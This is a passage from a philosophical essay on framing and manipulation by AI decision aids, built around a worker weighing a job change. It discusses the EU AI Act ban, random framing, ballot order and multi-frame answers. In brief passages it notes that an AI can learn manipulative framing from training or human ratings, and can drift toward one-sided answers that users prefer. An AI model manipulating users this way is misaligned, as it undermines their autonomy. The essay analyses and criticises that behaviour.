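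This also answers the worry that unavoidable framing makes manipulation unavoidable. A designer has to pick a first question, but she can care, as Nora does, whether it helps people see what matters to their decision.

Manipulation needn't always be wrong, all things considered. Sunstein defines it without assuming that it is wrong, and thinks a doctor might be right to manipulate a patient to protect the patient's health. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of manipulating a friend into not returning to an abusive partner. That may well be justified, though finding another way would plausibly have been better. Owen would need a justification of this kind, and a general belief in steady jobs is a much weaker reason than knowing that Ruth is in danger.

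### The European ban

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has banned manipulative AI systems that meet a series of conditions. Under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines, the ban applies only if a system meets all of them.

The ban applies only if the system uses subliminal techniques that people can't consciously perceive, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The guidelines describe manipulative techniques as typically exploiting cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or a person's situation, which is close to Rudinow's idea of playing on a weakness. But the guidelines don't always require a human to have intended the manipulation. They say a system might learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because such techniques earn it better ratings from people during training. The self-tuning product could therefore fall within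 the ban, although it isn't manipulative on Sunstein's account.

The techniques must also have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they take one they would not otherwise have taken. Establishing what they would otherwise have decided again raises the problem of the missing baseline. In practice, a regulator could compare users of one version with users of another. A difference of five decisions in a hundred might show that a question affects behaviour, but not that it appreciably impaired anybody's ability to decide, particularly if users could still see all the relevant facts.

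Finally, the distortion must cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and can affect the user or someone else. Under the guidelines, whether it is significant depends on factors such as how severe and reversible it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

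Most of what could go wrong in Ruth's conversation would probably be legal under this article. Staying in a decent job is hard to describe as significant harm, even if someone else's question led to the decision. A lender's AI would be more likely to violate the article if it used deceptive reassurance to get people with little savings to borrow against their homes. Under the guidelines, the ban doesn't cover a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the benefit to health outweighs the temporary discomfort of quitting. Owen, who thinks a steady job does people good, would presumably defend his question in a similar way.

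## Would choosing frames at random remove the designer's bias?

Owen uses his question about savings because it keeps people in their jobs. He couldn't pick it for that reason if a coin toss decided which question each user heard. His company could write two openings, have a computer pick one for Ruth at random, and truthfully tell her that nobody chose hers for its effect.

The political theorist Martin Wilkinson argues on a London School of Economics blog that whether a nudge manipulates people depends on what the nudger intends, because manipulating someone means trying to control what they think or do. A government that gives shoppers a cooling-off period isn't manipulating them if it doesn't mind whether they send the goods back. This gives a reason to think choosing frames at random would help, since a designer who leaves Ruth's question to a coin toss doesn't seem to be manipulating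 her either. Ivanković and Moles quote an earlier article by Wilkinson for the idea that a random layout leaves nobody "under anyone else's control".

Randomising would also answer Hausman and Welch's complaint that calculated shaping imposes one person's will on another. If the coin toss selects "What would you be giving up?" and Ruth decides to stay, the question may well have influenced her, but no executive's opinion about steady jobs determined which question she was asked.

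### Keeping reasons out of a decision

People have defended lotteries by arguing that they treat equal claims fairly, decide matters that reasons can't settle, and remove the incentive to lobby whoever decides. In *Three Arguments for Lotteries*, Stone holds that these arguments all appeal to a single "sanitizing effect". A draw doesn't use reasons, so a bad reason can't affect the result.

A lottery keeps out good reasons as well as bad ones. Stone therefore recommends one only when the bad reasons it keeps out outweigh the good ones, according to *The Luck of the Draw*, a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. For example, choosing a government by lot would make it pointless to bribe voters, but would also stop them from picking someone competent.

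Ruth's opening question could be chosen for bad reasons, such as a bank's wish to sell loans or a manager's opinion of self-employment, or for good ones, such as clarity and relevance to what she asked. If 95 of 100 people understand one wording and 70 understand another, tossing a coin between them ignores a strong reason to use the clearer one. Choosing at random makes more sense when several frames are about equally clear, accurate and relevant, because somebody's view of what users ought to do may well decide the choice otherwise.

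### Names on a ballot

Somebody's name has to come first on a ballot, so election officials have dealt with a version of this problem for decades. Parmer thinks ordering the names is plausibly a way of nudging voters. Until 1975, California listed incumbents first in most statewide elections. The state's Supreme Court struck that rule down and, as MIT Election Lab's *Ballot order effects* explains, rejected alphabetical order too. Alphabetical order helps Adams against Young at every election, even if nobody chose it for that reason. Similarly, if a company's AI opens with a particular question only because it came first in an alphabetical list, every user gets the same push even though nobody is steering them.

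California instead orders candidates' names by a randomly drawn alphabet, as Ho and Imai (2008) describe in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*. Officials put the 26 letters into identical opaque capsules, shake the container and draw the letters one by one. The resulting alphabet sets the order of names in the first of the state's 80 assembly districts. In each later district, the top name from the previous district moves to the bottom. With four candidates, each would come first in 20 districts.

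Ho and Imai used this lottery to measure how much ballot order matters, studying 473 candidates in 80 statewide races between 1978 and 2002. In general elections, order affected minor-party candidates but had no detectable effect on major-party candidates. In primaries, where voters can't choose by party because all the candidates belong to the same one, major-party candidates generally gained one to three percentage points from being listed first. This might have changed the winner in as many as 12% of primaries. In nonpartisan races, being listed first added two or three points.

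Other studies of ballot order have had mixed results. According to the MIT Election Lab, candidates in New York City's 1998 Democratic primary did better when listed first in almost 90% of contests. In almost 10% of those, the gain was larger than the winner's margin. But a study of California's 1998 general election found that some candidates lost votes when listed first. The highest estimate in the Center for Civic Design's *Best Practices Ballot Randomization* (2025) is a 10-point advantage for George W. Bush in 2000 from being listed first instead of last. Ho and Imai are sceptical of estimates like this. California draws only one alphabet per election, so the districts where Bush was listed first form a fixed pattern and may have differed in other ways. Researchers who test many candidates separately will also find some large effects by chance.

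The Center for Civic Design reports that in Ohio the effect was stronger in races with little publicity or little-known candidates. Ruth knows far more about her job than most voters know about the candidates in an obscure primary, so we can't infer from these figures how much the order of questions would affect her.

A more basic difference between ballots and reflection aids is that an election adds up everyone's votes, while nobody adds Ruth's decision to anyone else's. If each candidate is listed first equally often, the advantages roughly cancel in the total that decides the winner. If the AI's opening question leads Ruth to stay and a stranger to resign, the two effects cancel in the company's statistics, but the question has still changed what Ruth does. Rotation also gives candidates the equal treatment they are entitled to, but a bicycle shop and a freight company aren't entitled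 to equal treatment from Ruth's AI.

### The odds are a choice too

Suppose that 70% of users leave their jobs when the AI says that 60 of 100 comparable businesses still trade (the survival frame), and that 50% leave when it says that 40 have closed (the closure frame). This gap is larger than the evidence on such rewordings would lead us to expect, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. If nobody leaves only under the closure frame, 100 users divide as follows:

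| Number of users | Under the survival frame | Under the closure frame |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Leave | Leave |
| 30 | Stay | Stay |
| 20 | Leave | Stay |

With an even draw, 60% of users leave (0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 50). If the computer picks the survival frame nine times in ten, 68% leave (0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 50). A company that wanted more resignations could therefore get most of the possible increase by adjusting the odds, while still choosing each user's frame at random.

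Ivanković and Moles assume that their expert, Carolyn, can predict the effects of random layouts as well as fixed ones. A designer who knows the figures of 70% and 50% is in the same position. She has to choose the odds, and although she doesn't know which frame Ruth will get, she knows how any choice will affect her users as a group.

Even odds are an obvious choice, but uneven odds can also be impartial. The review of Stone's book distinguishes preventing partiality from giving everyone an equal chance, and cites the philosopher Matt Cavanagh, who thinks a lottery is just because it prevents partiality. An engineer might give each user only a 10% chance of seeing a new question in case it is confusing. But if a manager sets the same odds because he prefers 68% to 60%, his preference still influences the decision. As with Nora and Owen, we could ask whether he would change the odds if the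 frame's lean reversed.

Someone also has to write the list of frames. If three of the four frames on it lean towards the shop, an even draw will lean towards the shop three times in four. The social theorist Jon Elster makes a related point in a lecture on the Tanner Lectures website (2024): before a lottery can decide anything, someone has to assign its possible outcomes to actions, and they can't keep using further lotteries to do it. That assignment is harmless with a fair coin, since it doesn't matter which question is heads, but the choice of frames for the list affects the result. There is no complete set of possible frames to draw from impartially.

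Choosing evenly at random from a balanced list of frames would still stop the company from pushing all its users the same way. This reduces the systematic bias, but each user sees one frame, which influences them just as much as if an executive had picked it. In this example, the random choice determines what at least 20 in every 100 people do. If five people leave only under the closure frame, perhaps because bad odds make them want to prove everyone wrong, then 25 must leave only under the survival frame, and the random choice determines 30 decisions.

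Whether Ruth should prefer the coin to the executive depends on her objection to him. If she resents that a stranger wanted her to stay and arranged things accordingly, the coin removes her complaint. If she minds that her career depended on which of two equivalent figures she read, she has just as much reason to complain about the coin. She might even think the coin worse, since the executive was at least trying to help her.

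### Three objections

Thaler and Sunstein accept in *Choice Architecture* that a random layout could be called principled and is "in one sense neutral", but object that no practical manager would scatter the ingredients of a salad along the whole cafeteria line. Similarly, an AI that asked its questions in random order might ask Ruth about the rent on the shop before she had mentioned a shop.

But a designer can choose at random among arrangements that each make sense, and can fix confusion without giving up random choice. In Alaska's 2026 Senate race, the Republican incumbent, Dan Sullivan, faced Daniel J. Sullivan Jr. The state rotates names at random, so a voter could see the two names next to each other on the ballot. The incumbent sued to have his rival removed. The state's Supreme Court let the challenger stay on the primary ballot with different labelling, and officials printed "Incumbent"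 after the senator's name.

Thaler and Sunstein also point out that if every school picks its own layout at random, pupils at some schools will eat worse than pupils at others. This objection is serious when we know which outcome is better. If one frame leads people to borrow more than they can repay, randomising gives that frame to half of them for no good reason. The objection is weaker when nobody knows whether Ruth would be better off in her job or her shop. A fixed frame would treat her and a similar user alike, but it might mislead them both. Randomising may not be completely fair even then. The philosopher John Broome argues that when two patients have equal claims to a kidney, a lottery is fair but still leaves some unfairness, because only one gets it.

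Grill says that designers can avoid intended nudging by randomising between alternatives, "though this seems silly". That fits his view that there is nothing wrong with intending to influence people. If you know that one warning sign prevents more accidents than another, it would indeed be silly to choose between them at random. Drawing letters from capsules, as California does, may look silly too, but election officials have no business favouring a candidate, so it is reasonable for them to go to some trouble to avoid it. A software company has little more business favouring one of Ruth's options, so randomising between equally clear frames is closer to California's draw than to choosing a warning sign at random.

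Ivanković and Moles doubt that randomising gets rid of choice architecture. A truly random layout could harm people, like the one with iron-enriched food at the front, so someone would need a veto. They ask why designers who may exclude harmful layouts shouldn't also exclude those that do no good. The designer would then be judging effects again, and choosing at random only among the layouts she hadn't excluded.

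It seems right that randomising can't replace judgement, since no company should put every possible frame in the draw. But a designer can exclude frames for reasons that don't depend on which option people choose. She can drop a question because it assumes something false, is confusing or is designed to make Ruth feel guilty, whichever option it favours. Dropping a question because too many people resign after hearing it does depend on what they choose. A manager who wanted people to keep their jobs could still abuse the process by finding something confusing about every question that favours the shop. It would help if the company settled the list before anyone knew how each frame affected decisions.

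Ivanković and Moles also find it hard to imagine what a random park would look like, or how a doctor could randomise the way she presents a diagnosis. An AI can use a random number to choose whether to quote the survivors or the closures, which would be awkward for a doctor in the middle of a difficult conversation. But the twenty replies that follow are much harder to randomise, because each has to respond to what Ruth has just said.

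### Varied wording is not random framing

A language model usually writes by giving each possible next word a probability and picking one partly by chance, a process called sampling. Two users who type the same message can therefore get different replies, so a company might conclude that its AI already randomises frames.

Suppose the company generates 100 openings for Ruth's conversation and no two are alike. Ninety lean towards caution by asking about a risk, such as her savings, her pension, the rent or her partner's worries. Ten ask what she hopes the shop would be like. Those 90/10 odds come from the model's training, and nobody at the company chose them or perhaps even knows them. Making the sampling more random would vary the wording further, but it wouldn't guarantee even odds between the two kinds of question.

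Some experiments described earlier suggest that texts can vary and still lean the same way. Zhang and colleagues found that random sampling seldom changed a model's advice. Tarvirdians and colleagues and Fisher, Feng and colleagues tested supposedly neutral chatbots that could still move different kinds of users in the same direction. This evidence is indirect, because none of these researchers collected many openings to the same conversation and counted how many leaned each way.

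Sampling also differs from a random draw because the user's mood affects the model's output, whereas it would not affect a random draw. To randomise Ruth's opening question, the company would have to write down the frames, set their odds, pick one with a random-number generator, instruct the model to use it and check that it did. The model would still determine the emphasis in the rest of the conversation, so randomising the first question might remove only a small part of its bias.

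### What a random draw can reveal

A company that randomises properly can learn something about what its users want. Economists normally infer people's preferences from their choices. This doesn't work for someone who would leave under one frame and stay under the other, because the two choices point to opposite preferences. Goldin (2015), in *Which Way To Nudge?*, starts instead with the consistent choosers, who would do the same under both frames. With the figures above, his method works like this:

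1. The closure frame discourages leaving, but 50% of the people who see it leave anyway. They would presumably leave under the survival frame too.
2. The survival frame encourages leaving, but 30% of the people who see it stay anyway. They would presumably stay under the closure frame too.
3. So 80% of users are consistent choosers, and 50 ÷ (50 + 30), or 62.5%, of them prefer to leave.

The company can work out what proportion of people are consistent choosers without showing anyone both frames, because random assignment makes the two groups alike on average. It still can't tell whether any particular person who left after reading the survival figure is a consistent chooser.

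The method rests on four assumptions, which Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, set out formally:

- Who gets which frame is unrelated to what they would choose. A random draw ensures this, but sampling from a language model doesn't, since hopeful users might get hopeful questions.
- The frame pushes everyone it affects in the same direction. If five people in 100 leave only under the closure frame, the calculation wrongly counts them as consistent. In that case, 45 always leave and 25 always stay, so about 64% of the consistent choosers prefer to leave.
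- Consistent choosers prefer what they choose. This fails if people make the same mistake under both frames, for example because would-be shop owners overrate their own chances whichever figure they read.
- The frame doesn't change what people prefer. Someone who wants hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer isn't showing a framing effect, because the season changes what he wants.

The last assumption is plausible for the survival and closure figures, because they state the same fact, but less so for a question about regret, which might remind Ruth of something she cares about and so change her preference. Goldin's method therefore suits equivalence framing better than emphasis framing.

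It also gives no direct information about the other 20%, who matter most to a designer choosing between the two frames because the choice affects only their decisions. Thaler and Sunstein once suggested nudging in whichever direction makes the fewest people opt out. Here, that would favour the survival frame, since 30% go against it and 50% go against the closure frame. But as Goldin points out, when a frame pushes everyone the same way, all the people who go against it are consistent choosers, so the rule reflects only the preferences of people the frame doesn't affect.

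The 20% may well want something different from the other users. Goldin expects experience, education and income to affect both what people prefer and how easily a frame sways them. Someone who has run a business before might ignore either figure and also be more eager to leave. Someone short of money might have less attention to spare for the decision and more reason to want a salary. The share of all users who prefer leaving could be anywhere from 50%, if none of the 20% would rather leave, to 70%, if all of them would. Choosing frames at random can't narrow that range by itself.

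Goldin suggests two ways to narrow it. One is to find a setting in which people choose what they really prefer. In his example, a sandwich shop gives customers a free apple or orange. When oranges are more prominent, 82.5% of customers take an orange, and when apples are more prominent, 52.5% still do. When the fruits are equally prominent, 60% take an orange, and Goldin supposes that this is the share who really prefer oranges. If so, oranges are preferred by 75% of the customers who would take the same fruit under either display, but by only 25% of those whose choice depends on the display. The shop should therefore make the apples more prominent, even though most of its customers prefer oranges.

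The company could try the same thing by offering some randomly selected users several sessions with a good careers adviser. Suppose 54% of them leave. Since 50% would leave under either frame, the other four points must come from the 20% whom the frame sways, so only a fifth of that group prefer leaving. But advisers have to frame the decision too, so it's doubtful that their clients' choices show what people really want.

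Goldin's other method is to divide people into similar groups and assume that, within each group, the people whom the frame sways have the same preferences as those it doesn't. In an invented example about pensions, 57% of the consistent choosers want to enrol. But most of the employees whom the default sways didn't go to university, and non-graduates are less keen on the pension. After allowing for this, Goldin estimates that only 44% of the swayed employees want to enrol. Goldin and Reck also found, in real pension data, that employees' sensitivity to the default was strongly related to whether they preferred to enrol. A company could group its users by savings or experience, but it would have to collect that information, and people with the same savings can still differ in how anxious they are.

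What the company learns may give it a reason to stop randomising. If the adviser's 54% is right, 16 of the 20 people in every 100 whom the frame sways would rather stay. Choosing frames at random with equal odds gives about ten of the 20 the outcome they don't want, while showing everyone the closure frame does this to only four. The company would then be steering people, but towards the outcome most of the 20 prefer. If the true figure were 62%, however, 12 of the 20 would rather leave, and the closure frame would be the wrong choice.

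## Does showing several framings of one decision help?

A random draw shows Ruth only one frame. An alternative criterion is for the AI to give the same facts in two or more frames when a decision is sensitive to framing, and let the person compare them. Ruth would read both the survival figure and the closure figure, and see her first-year income described both as earnings and as a pay cut.

One reason to show Ruth opposed frames is that they may cancel, leaving neither with much influence on her decision. Another is that she may learn something if her preference changes between them. By randomising, the company can estimate roughly how many of its users a frame sways, but Ruth can't learn from that whether she is one of them. She could find out by reading one figure, noting which way she leans, and then reading the other.

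These two reasons call for different designs. If the aim is for the frames to cancel out, the AI should probably put both figures in the same sentence. But then Ruth has only one reaction, and she can't see whether a different framing would have changed it. If the AI asks for her reaction to each figure in turn, the first figure has more influence, and someone who has just said she would resign may stick to that answer to avoid looking fickle.

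### Do opposed frames cancel?

The evidence is fairly encouraging when the framings are equivalent wordings of the same decision. In most framing experiments, people don't notice that the two descriptions match. In *Against extensionality*, Bermúdez (2022) says that they typically back-pedal when someone points this out, and he cites a 1999 study by Bernstein, Chapman and Elstein in which showing both frames at once reduced the bias. In a 2001 experiment, the political scientist James Druckman gave some people both wordings of the disease problem. They chose the certain rescue at a rate between those of the two groups that read only one wording. In 2004 he tested several such problems. The usual framing effects appeared among people who read one wording and worked alone, but mostly disappeared among people who also read the opposite wording or discussed the problem with others who had read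 it.

Landing between the two frames is not the same as cancelling, though. The square-root version of prospect theory used earlier for the disease problem shows why. Suppose someone reads that 200 people will be saved and 400 will die, and simply adds the two feelings together:

- The certain option is worth √200 − √400, or about −5.9.
- The gamble is worth one third of √600 minus two thirds of √600, or about −8.2.

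The certain option scores higher, because the gain wording favours certainty by more than the loss wording favours the gamble. But if losses count double, as they roughly do in many estimates, the certain option is worth about −25.9 and the gamble about −24.5, so the gamble scores higher. Nobody knows whether people add up their feelings in this way. The calculation shows only that two opposed frames can fail to cancel out, and that the option they favour overall can depend on the reader.

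A fuller description can even push everyone the same way. Bermúdez describes experiments by Magen, Dweck and Gross, later joined by others, on choices such as $5 today or $10 in a month. This wording leaves out that someone who takes the $5 gets $0 in a month, and someone who waits gets $0 today. When the researchers included the zeros, people became more willing to wait, although anyone could have worked them out. Both descriptions are accurate, and the second is more complete. It would be odd to object to the extra information, but a designer who added it could not say that it had no effect.

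Studies of politics provide better evidence about emphasis, because parties compete by stressing different considerations. In 2004 Sniderman and Theriault reported experiments on questions such as whether to allow a rally by an extremist group. Participants heard an argument about free speech, one about public safety, or both. Those who heard only one argument moved towards its side, while those who heard both were more likely to take the side that fitted their general values. This suggests that studies using one frame at a time exaggerate how easily framing changes people's opinions.

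Chong and Druckman's 2007 experiments complicate this. They studied opinions about a rally and a plan to limit urban growth, and first had other people judge how persuasive various arguments were. "Strong" here means that those people found an argument persuasive, which doesn't mean that it was a good one. People who read two opposing strong arguments held opinions close to those of people who had read neither. When people read a strong argument and an opposing weak one, the strong one prevailed, even if they read the weak one more than once.

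So if Ruth's AI gives her one consideration for each side, the result may depend on which is more vivid. "You have customers waiting" is vivid and easy to grasp, while "Your employer pays into your pension" is dull, though it may matter more over thirty years. A designer could try to make the pension equally vivid, perhaps by describing Ruth's life at 70, but the designer would then have to decide how vivid it should be.

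Sniderman and Theriault's result is also harder to apply to Ruth than to a voter. A voter who cares much more about free speech than about public order can use that value to choose between the arguments. Ruth's difficulty is that she values both independence and security, and they favor different choices.

### When a changed preference isn't a mistake

Under the extensionality principle, which decision theorists generally accept, how we describe an outcome should not affect how much we value it. If the principle is right, Ruth has made a mistake whenever her preference changes between two descriptions of the same outcome. The philosopher Bermúdez thinks the principle is wrong for some complicated decisions.

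One of his examples is Agamemnon, who in Aeschylus's play can sail for Troy only if he sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis. Agamemnon would rather follow Artemis's will than fail his ships and his people, but he would rather fail them than murder his daughter. He knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act.

Ruth could be in a similar position, with less at stake. Write *o* for leaving to open the shop, and A for staying in her job. F₁(*o*) is leaving, seen as working for herself, and F₂(*o*) is leaving, seen as risking her household's security. She might then have these preferences:

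F₁(*o*) is better than A, and A is better than F₂(*o*).

Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical. With ordinary cyclical preferences, someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so whatever she picks, there is something she would rather have. Ruth's preferences don't form such a circle if she ranks outcomes under a description, and Bermúdez argues that we always rank outcomes this way. Ruth, for example, can only think about the shop under some description.

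This shows that such preferences are possible, but he also needs to show that they can be rational. His argument has roughly four steps:

1. Rational preferences rest on reasons.
2. In a complicated decision, some reasons are visible under one frame and almost invisible under another.
3. Someone who deliberates well should be sensitive to all the reasons that might bear on the choice, and so to more than one frame.
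4. If that leaves her valuing the same outcome differently under different frames, her preferences inherit the rationality of the process that produced them.

His cases involve people who know they are looking at one outcome in two ways. He doesn't defend the reversals in classic experiments such as the disease problem, in which people don't notice that the options are the same.

A reflection aid should therefore respond differently when two framings give the same facts and when they raise different considerations. If Ruth leans towards the shop on reading that 60 businesses survive and away from it on reading that 40 close, the AI should point out that the figures are equivalent. She is probably reacting to the wording, unless she took the choice of figure as a hint about her plan. If she leans one way when she thinks about independence and the other way when she thinks about security, the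 AI should help her compare the two considerations rather than tell her she has been inconsistent.

We can accept this rule and still doubt the theory. We could say that Ruth likes the shop because of the independence, dislikes it because of the risk, and hasn't yet settled how much each matters. On this description she has one unfinished preference rather than two rational preferences about the same outcome. The difference is partly about words, but it affects when an aid has done its job. Conflicting preferences may be a good response to Ruth's situation, but she still has to decide whether to hand in her notice, and step 4 doesn't settle which frame she should act on.

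Bermúdez describes how someone might reason from one frame to another. Two people are stuck in a snowdrift, and each can dig or stay in the warm car. Thinking only of himself, one of them would most like to stay inside while the other digs. He would rather they both dug than dig alone, partly because it is fairer. He may then notice that staying inside while the other digs is just as unfair as digging alone. Fairness gives him a reason to consider how things turn out for both of them, and from that point of view it is best if both dig.

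Ruth might do something similar if she thinks it would be unfair for her partner to quit and leave her to pay the mortgage. She could then notice that her own plan would leave her partner to pay it. This works because one value, fairness, applies under both frames. Independence and security may have no such value in common, in which case she has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

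More frames aren't always better. Bermúdez's other main example is Macbeth, who sees killing King Duncan both as murdering a guest and as bravely taking the throne. He would surely have done better never to adopt the second frame. An AI that offers frames needs a way to leave out bad ones, and the requirement to be sensitive to many reasons doesn't provide it.

### Showing a frame and taking it up

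Bermúdez proposes four skills for arguments between people who frame an issue differently, such as when one talks about gun control and the other about gun safety. Each person steps back from their own frame, imagines what it is like to hold the other, keeps both in mind at once, and examines the reasons that each frame highlights. He says that just knowing about the other side's frame isn't enough. He also says that researchers have not studied these skills directly, but that psychologists have studied similar ones, such as the distancing from one's own thoughts that patients learn in cognitive behavioural therapy.

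If he is right, an AI can't do all of this by printing two paragraphs. Ruth may read "you could also see this as a risk to your household", agree that one could, and carry on thinking about the shop. The AI might do better to ask her to describe an ordinary Tuesday in the shop's second year, and then one in the same year at the freight company. This would take longer, but each description would include some of Ruth's own words.

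Making frames so vivid carries a risk. In a 1975 experiment that Bermúdez recounts, Mischel and Baker told children that they could have a small treat immediately or a better one if they waited. Children prompted to think of marshmallows as white, puffy clouds, or of pretzels as little brown logs, waited 13 minutes on average, compared with 5 minutes for those prompted to think of the marshmallows as yummy and chewy, or the pretzels as salty and crunchy. No child got both prompts, so we don't know which would have had the stronger effect. But if Ruth is angry with her boss, imagining the moment she resigns may tempt her as thinking about the taste tempted the children, and a paragraph about pension contributions might do little to balance it.

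### Covering the range of reasonable answers

AI researchers have a related aim called Overton pluralism, which Sorensen and colleagues describe in a 2024 paper on pluralism in AI. An Overton-pluralistic model responds to a question with the whole range of reasonable answers instead of picking one. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of positions that a society treats as acceptable at a given time. Overton pluralism closely resembles "reasonable pluralism", one of the techniques for approximating neutrality described earlier.

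Fisher and colleagues suggest several ways to build such a model, including training it on material from people across the political spectrum and combining answers from models with different biases. They also cite research suggesting that ordinary training on human feedback already pushes models in this direction.

An AI can offer several answers but frame them all the same way. It could tell Ruth that she might resign and lose her salary, stay and lose her customers, or wait and lose another year. All three answers are reasonable, but each is described as a loss. An AI could also describe leaving as both a gain and a loss without mentioning that she could wait. A reflection aid probably needs to vary both the answers and the frames.

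In Velez and colleagues' test about social media, the chatbot that went through the pros and cons left opinions less favourable than the one that gave only a positive view, so covering both sides can remove some of the influence of a one-sided answer. But the test only compared the two versions, so it doesn't show whether the balanced one also influenced opinions. Giving both probabilities also made the advice of the language models that Zhang and colleagues tested more consistent, but people who read both may be less thorough than the models.

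Users may not like answers that show several framings. Fisher and colleagues cite several studies in which people preferred models that reinforced their own views. They also warn that answers with many perspectives tend to be long, can overload the reader, and may include irrelevant material for the sake of breadth. If a company trains its AI to give replies that users rate highly, the AI could gradually stop offering a second frame without anyone deciding that it should.

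### What the designer still has to choose

Someone has to decide which frames are reasonable. Fisher and colleagues take the idea from Rawls, who deliberately left the word "reasonable" vague. For Ruth, "a chance to work for yourself" and "a risk to your household" both seem fair. "A betrayal of the employer who trained you" probably doesn't, though someone with a strong sense of loyalty might disagree. "A way to spend more time outdoors" sounds pleasant but is false of a repair shop. A sensible test is whether a frame draws attention to something true that Ruth could recognise, on reflection, as a reason. This test excludes the outdoors frame, but whether the betrayal frame passes depends on Ruth, so the AI may have to ask her.

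The AI also has to present one frame first. If query theory is right, that frame will influence Ruth's thoughts more than the later ones. The AI could pick the order at random or begin with the frame Ruth used herself. Beginning with hers is natural in conversation, but it gives that frame an advantage it may not deserve.

Order matters more if people don't finish reading. Return to the group in which 70% leave after reading the survival frame and 50% after reading the closure frame, and suppose that 60% leave if they read both. If 60 of every 100 users stop after the first frame, the company gets these results:

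| Frame that comes first | Those who stop early | Those who read both | Total who leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 70% of 60 = 42 | 60% of 40 = 24 | 66 |
| Closure | 50% of 60 = 30 | 60% of 40 = 24 | 54 |

The choice of order still changes 12 decisions in every 100, compared with 20 if the company showed only one frame. Adding a third and fourth frame would make the answer more complete, but even fewer people might reach the end. For a simple figure, the best solution is to put both frames in one sentence short enough to be read as a unit, such as "60 of 100 still trade and 40 have closed". That isn't possible for a frame that takes a paragraph to explain.

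Deciding how much space to give each framing is harder when the evidence strongly favors one side. Equal treatment can then create a false balance, which Fisher and colleagues call "both-sidesism". Suppose Ruth finds a cheap unit, and 19 of the 20 surveyors who have inspected it over the years reported that it floods. An AI that gave the 19 and the twentieth equally long paragraphs would mislead her, even if every sentence was accurate. Fisher and colleagues also note that the quality of available information can differ between viewpoints, so an AI that insisted on balance might have to pad one side with material it would otherwise reject.

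Showing several frames doesn't require this kind of balance, because frames can differ while the facts stay the same. The AI can say that 19 of 20 surveyors reported flooding and one did not, which presents the evidence in both frames and keeps its proportions. It can then ask whether Ruth sees the low rent as a saving or as compensation for a wet floor. She may reasonably be torn about that, but she has no comparable reason to be torn about whether the unit floods.

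The distinction is less clear when the evidence concerns what will make Ruth happy. Suppose the AI knew that most people who had left similar jobs were glad they had. It would be wrong to hide this for the sake of balance or to treat it as settling the matter for her. A good answer would give the figure, say who it covers, and still describe what she would be giving up.

### A sample answer for Ruth

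Here is how an AI might answer if Ruth asked for help and it tried to follow all of this advice:

> Of 100 businesses like yours, 60 still trade after five years and 40 have closed, though some of those 40 were sound businesses whose owners retired. The shop would earn you about £28,000 in its first year, about £20,000 less than you earn now. Your savings would cover fourteen months of household costs, which gives you more than a year to try it and little to fall back on if it takes longer. Your waiting list is a good sign if you see this mainly as a chance to work for yourself, while your employer's pension contributions matter more if you see it mainly as a decision about your household's security. Your employer has twice rehired people who left, but you can't count on that. You could also stay for now and look at this again in six months. Does your answer change depending on which of these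 descriptions you have in mind, and if so, what changes it?

This is better than either column of the original table. It gives Ruth both survival figures and both descriptions of her income, and it mentions both the pension and the rehired colleagues. It is also short enough that she will probably read it all.

The answer still favors one option or another in places. It mentions the businesses that survived before those that closed, and its remark about retired owners makes the 40 closures sound less worrying. It doesn't add that some of the 60 survivors barely make a living. "A chance to work for yourself" also sounds more attractive than "a decision about your household's security". On the other side, the answer warns her about the rehired colleagues but not that the freight company could make her redundant next year. Waiting comes last, when she may want to stop thinking about the decision,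 and it seems to have no drawback, even though some of the people on her waiting list may not wait six months.

A careful designer could fix most of these one at a time. She could add a sentence about struggling survivors, another about redundancy and a third about impatient customers, which would make the answer 50% longer. It would be harder for her to notice that the frames are all about income, risk and independence. None is about whether Ruth would miss her colleagues or still enjoy mending bicycles if she had to do it every day. The answer also leaves out the option of asking to go part-time and opening the shop three days a week, which Ruth might not think of even if she compared every description the AI gave her.

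## Can users endorse the framing they receive?

Even a careful answer with several framings will favor some choices over others, so a designer might ask Ruth whether she accepts that influence. An endorsed frame is one the user accepts, before or after the decision, knowing how it tends to influence choices. Suppose Ruth knows that an opening question about savings makes people more likely to keep their jobs, and still wants the AI to ask it first. The company can then say it is doing what she wants, which Owen can't say about his question.

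Thaler and Sunstein have a similar standard for nudges, which should "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, admits that this doesn't tell us whether to use people's judgements from before the nudge or after it. Often it makes no difference. In one of his examples, Luke has heart disease and sometimes forgets his medication, so his doctor texts him reminders. Luke wanted to take the pills all along, and he is glad to get the reminders. Ruth's case is harder because she came to the AI without knowing what she wanted.

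### Before, during and after

Ruth could endorse a frame at three points:

- **Consent:** she agrees to the frame before the AI uses it.
- **Acceptance:** she goes along with it while the AI is using it, knowing that it is there.
- **Approval:** she looks back after the decision and is content that the AI used it.

Suppose that on a quiet Sunday Ruth reads how the question about savings affects people, and tells the AI to ask it first whenever she talks about resigning. On Thursday her boss shouts at her, and she tells the AI to skip the question and help her write her notice. The AI asks it anyway, and she stays in her job. She consented to the question on Sunday and is glad of it a year later, but she didn't accept it on Thursday. If her employer had made her redundant that spring, she might not have approved of it later either, although the question would have been just as good.

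People can also approve of an influence they never asked for. In an example from Sunstein, Jonathan liked talking on the phone while driving until a series of vivid warnings put him off. He now can't imagine why anyone would do it.

Endorsing a frame requires more than approving of the outcome it leads to. Ruth could be happy at the freight company and still be furious to learn how the AI kept her there. Hausman distinguishes preferences among nudges from preferences among their outcomes, and takes Thaler and Sunstein's standard to be about outcomes, since people may not know they were nudged.

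### Approval that the frame produced

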